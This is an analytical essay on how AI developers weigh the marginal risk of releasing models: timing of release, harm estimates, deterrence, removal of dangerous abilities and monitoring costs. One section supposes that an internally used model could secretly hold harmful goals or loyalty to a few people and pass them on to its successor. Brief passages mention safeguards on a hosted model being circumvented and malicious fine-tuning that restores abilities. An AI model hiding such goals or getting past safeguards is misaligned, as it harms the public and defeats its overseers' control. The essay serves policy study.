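It can also be hard to tell whether two models are equally capable. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the open model GLM-5.2 matched leading American models in two security evaluations. Britain's AI Security Institute, however, rated it equal to a closed model from four months earlier. A developer that wanted to publish could pick the result that better supported publishing.

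Small increases in risk can also add up. If each new model raises the risk by 10% over the last one, each increase looks minor, but after ten releases the risk is 2.6 times as high. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state whether they are comparing a model with a world without modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available. Only the first comparison would show the whole increase.

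Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) accepts comparisons with competitors but adds some checks. If Anthropic judges the risk from the industry's models to be high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must explain how its abilities and safeguards compare with its competitors'. If its small contribution is a major reason for the decision, the company's board and a separate trust must approve the risk report. *Marginal risk is BS* objects to this approach, arguing that "everyone else is doing it" is a poor excuse for endangering lives and makes cooperation harder.

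This objection is convincing when a company weakens the safeguards on a dangerous model. It is less convincing when attackers would gain nothing from a release, because withholding the model would then hurt honest users without protecting anyone. But a developer that publishes a model's weights has to be right about what attackers would gain on the day it publishes them. Tse and colleagues point out that this judgment doesn't settle how much harm the model could do later, since other people may retrain it.

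### How bad and how often

In the earlier fraud example, defenders stopped three-quarters of attempts. The rest would cost $3.65 million a year, which many societies would accept in exchange for a model that helps millions of people.

A catastrophe can be worse even if defenders stop a larger share of attempts. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the risk in stages, starting with how many people have the means and intent to carry out an attack and ending with how many people might die. The invented figures below show how such an estimate works.

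| Stage | Figure |
|---|---|
| Groups that attempt an attack each year | 10 |
| Chance that a group makes a working weapon | 5% |
| Chance that it then uses the weapon successfully | 20% |
| Chance that the attack starts an epidemic | 10% |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 10 million |

Multiplying the first four figures gives one epidemic per century, or an average of 100,000 deaths a year. If defenders stopped 90% of the plots, the average would still be 10,000 deaths a year. Someone who looked only at the share of attempts stopped would worry more about the fraud.

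Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that analysts can't list all the large-scale harms that advanced AI might cause, let alone estimate how likely each one is. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Schuett, Williams and colleagues advise against letting a comparison of estimated risk with a fixed limit determine whether a model is released. They would also use thresholds based on a model's capabilities and the safeguards they require. Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* describes such thresholds as one of the few mechanisms that might lead a company to refuse a release.

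A rough estimate is still often enough to tell which risk is worse. If the average of 10,000 deaths a year were 100 times too high, the true figure would be 100 deaths a year, which is still much worse than losing $3.65 million. A developer could therefore reasonably publish a model that helps people commit small frauds and withhold one that helps them cause pandemics, even if defenders detected the pandemic plots more reliably.

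### What waiting costs

*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from June 2026, warns that keeping a finished model from the public can be dangerous if its developer still uses it internally. The developer may use the model to build a more capable one. If the first model secretly has harmful goals, or serves only a few people at the company, it may pass those goals or that loyalty on to its successor. By the time anyone considers releasing the successor, it may be too late to intervene.

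Delay also makes it harder for outsiders to study the technology and prepare for it. If a company finishes a new model every three months and keeps each one private for six, its staff will always have a model two generations ahead of the public's. According to the essay, sharing a model with a few partners provides some of the benefits of release, but probably not most of them.

The essay concedes that delaying a release reduces misuse in the near term. It considers the effect over one to five years unclear, because public use reveals risks and lets more defenders prepare. It also accepts that a public release would speed up competitors' AI research, and calls this plausibly the biggest downside. It tentatively recommends that developers not delay a release unless they also slow development and internal use.

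This argument changes the answer for Claude Mythos. The timing test favoured giving defenders a head start, but the essay tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released the model soon after training, because it posed little risk of a global catastrophe. That reasoning gives too little weight to smaller attacks. Some of the flaws that Mozilla fixed during its early access might otherwise have led to serious, though not catastrophic, break-ins. The essay makes a good case for keeping head starts short and restricting risky internal use during them. Its argument is much weaker for releasing a model that gives strong help with biological weapons, and the essay itself says that delaying the first such models probably reduces short-term risk.

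Keeping a model on its developer's servers also concentrates power, even after general release. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes an MIT Technology Review article in which Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute calls preventing this concentration the clearest argument for open models. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* describes how quickly users can lose a hosted model. On June 12, 2026, Amazon told the White House that someone had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model. The White House then barred foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic withdrew both entirely because the rule was so hard to follow.

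A hospital that ran an open model on its own computers could keep using it even if the developer withdrew it. That could be reason enough to publish the weights of a model that adds little danger. The argument would be much harder to accept for a dangerous model, because withdrawing it is the main way to correct a mistake.

### Whether resilience replaces the test

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They want resilience, society's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm, to become central to managing AI risks. Kapoor and Narayanan make the case at greater length in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that restrictions can gain a few months at most, because open models are only months behind the best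 closed ones. They add that restrictions depend on a single barrier, which could fail if somebody discovered a much cheaper way to train models.

Better defences work no matter which model an attacker uses. When computer worms began to spread across the internet, people improved browsers and operating systems, installed patches faster and paid for reports of flaws, rather than restricting access to the internet. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the transition was painful and that attackers had the advantage for a time.

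Kapoor and Narayanan reject strict limits on models as the main remedy for slow defences, but they don't deny that the speed of the defences matters. Their position mostly changes the numbers used in the timing test. Screening DNA orders makes a biological attack take longer, and faster patching shortens the response to hacking. Some defences also help when the response comes too late, as backups do when criminals lock a company's files.

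The next table uses the earlier formula, in which harm takes an average of 30 days and detection and response take 10. It assumes that 20 of every 100 attempts use one developer's hosted model and that attackers who lose access give up.

| Measure | Attempts that succeed, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No new measure | 25 |
| The developer stops all misuse of its own model | 20 |
| Better defences everywhere raise the average time to harm to 90 days | 10 |
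| The same defences also cut detection and response to 5 days | 5 |

Even perfect monitoring by one company prevents only a fifth of the successful attempts. The broader defences prevent at least three-fifths, including attempts that use open models. If hospitals could patch their software within hours and restore files from protected backups, a developer might safely publish a hacking model that it should otherwise keep on its own servers.

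A developer has to decide with the defences that exist today. Kapoor and Narayanan say that many schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and they blame the US government's slow policymaking for the lack of investment. They also accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time. There is good reason to use that time to strengthen defences, which can make later head starts unnecessary, but plans for better defences don't justify releasing a dangerous model now.

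Lambert is more optimistic about existing defences, at least against hacking. He argued in autumn 2026 that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos in April. He expected more attacks, but not a sudden change in the level of danger. After October's wave of newly disclosed flaws, he largely stood by this view but admitted he was nervous about it. His argument doesn't apply to biology, because a software update can't protect a population.

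### Catching the culprit afterwards

Detection that comes too late for one victim can still protect others by discouraging future criminals. Suppose a fraudster could gain $20,000 by cloning a voice and dreads punishment as much as losing $100,000. The fraud stops being worthwhile once the chance of punishment exceeds 20%.

Suppose also that the victim pays in bitcoin within an hour, so the harm comes before detection whether the model is hosted or open. A host that checks its customers' identities and keeps records might help the police catch 60% of fraudsters, while only 5% of those with private copies get caught. The expected punishment is then $60,000 with the hosted model and $5,000 with the open one. The timing test gives the same result for both, but only hosting would deter this fraudster.

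Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, says in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* that he expects ransomware criminals to use open models "without leaving traces for law enforcement to find" once those models are as good at finding flaws as the best closed ones.

Deterrence works only on people who fear being caught. The FBI publicly blamed North Korea for the Bybit theft, yet it believes a North Korean group later robbed Binance. A terrorist may expect to die in the attack. Criminals who use stolen accounts or live beyond the reach of the police also have less to fear. A developer can count on some deterrence against ordinary fraud and harassment, but very little against state hacking or mass murder.

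### Removing the dangerous ability

If a model can't help with a particular crime, it doesn't matter how long people would take to notice the attempt. One way to achieve this is to remove hazardous material from the data before training. Schuett and colleagues suggested that NIST, the US standards agency, add training data audits to its list of example safeguards.

When a dangerous ability is narrow, removing it can reverse a decision not to release the model. In the earlier example of a model that gives unusually good advice on growing viruses, permanently removing that knowledge would let the developer publish the weights, even though police and hospitals would respond no faster than before.

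Removing dangerous knowledge from a model is much less practical for hacking, because a programmer needs the same knowledge to fix a flaw as an attacker needs to exploit it. People can also restore the removed knowledge by retraining the model or giving it the missing documents, so the developer should do the same when testing it. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) describes one such test, called "malicious fine-tuning". Researchers trained gpt-oss on tasks related to creating biological threats while it had access to the web. They also trained it on hacking contests, then compared its results with those of other models.

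If a test like this restores the dangerous ability, timing matters again. Passing it is good evidence, but future attackers may have better methods than today's testers, so a developer that plans to publish should leave a wide margin.

### The price of being watched

A developer can often detect misuse sooner by watching its users more closely. In an earlier example, a check on ten million accounts flagged 100 misusers and 10,000 innocent people. If investigating all of them stops each misuser from committing a $5,000 fraud, it saves $500,000, or $50 for each innocent person whose conversations a stranger reads. People ask chatbots about illnesses, divorces and legal trouble, and many would consider $50 far too little to justify reading those conversations. Most people would probably accept the intrusion if one of the 100 were planning a mass poisoning.

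The US government has misjudged this tradeoff before. Kapoor and Narayanan recount how it restricted exports of encryption software and proposed giving itself a way to read private communications, because it feared that criminals would use encryption to hide from the police. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually undid the restrictions. Encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping, so weakening it to catch criminals would have made it easier to steal from ordinary people.

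Too little monitoring could also harm privacy in the long run. Breaking Defense (2026) warns that a major terrorist attack involving AI could lead governments to require data collection and surveillance. That risk is a good reason to monitor the most dangerous abilities carefully, but it doesn't justify reading everyone's messages.

Developers can make monitoring less intrusive by having software check most conversations, deleting records quickly and reserving closer monitoring for people who ask for dangerous abilities. Where these measures aren't enough, privacy can be a good reason to release a model's weights even if monitoring would catch misuse before it did harm. Suppose a model writes notes for medical clinics, and its worst likely misuse is small-scale insurance fraud. A host that read every note might catch the fraud before an insurer paid, but it would also have a copy of every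 patient's private information. It would be better to publish the weights and let clinics run the model themselves.

### When timing does decide

Timing settles a choice between two forms or dates of release when four conditions hold.

1. The model makes serious harm noticeably more likely than freely available tools do, and the developer can't remove the dangerous ability.
2. One option would let people stop clearly more of the harm in time.
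3. The harm it prevents outweighs what it costs in delay, lost privacy and concentrated power.
4. Society can bear the harm that still gets through.

The second condition fails if nobody uses the extra time. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights for safety testing because the model was skilled at hacking. Testing can improve a model's safeguards, but it doesn't patch anyone's software. If the fourth condition fails for both options, the developer should withhold the ability.

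People can agree on every time estimate and still disagree about the third condition. Suppose a company has a model that is unusually good at hacking hospitals, and the makers of the hospitals' software have just released patches for the flaws it found. Two employees, Ruth and Omar, have to recommend whether to publish the weights today or in 60 days. They agree that attackers with the model could break into an unpatched hospital within seven days and that a typical hospital needs 43 days to install the patches. If the company publishes today, the harm will usually come before the patches are installed.

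They also agree that publishing today would lead to 12 extra ransomware attacks costing $1 million each, and that waiting would prevent nearly all of them. Earlier access would be worth $9 million to clinics and researchers who can't send their data to an outside company. Waiting is therefore better by about $3 million, and Omar recommends it. Ruth would publish today. She thinks it is dangerous for one company to control such a model for another two months, and she would give up more than $3 million to prevent that.

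Measuring the attackers' speed more carefully wouldn't resolve their disagreement. Even if a break-in took 14 days instead of seven, most hospitals would still be unpatched. But if hospitals could install the patches in five days, publishing today might lead to only two extra attacks. The benefits would then exceed the damage by $7 million, and Omar would publish too.
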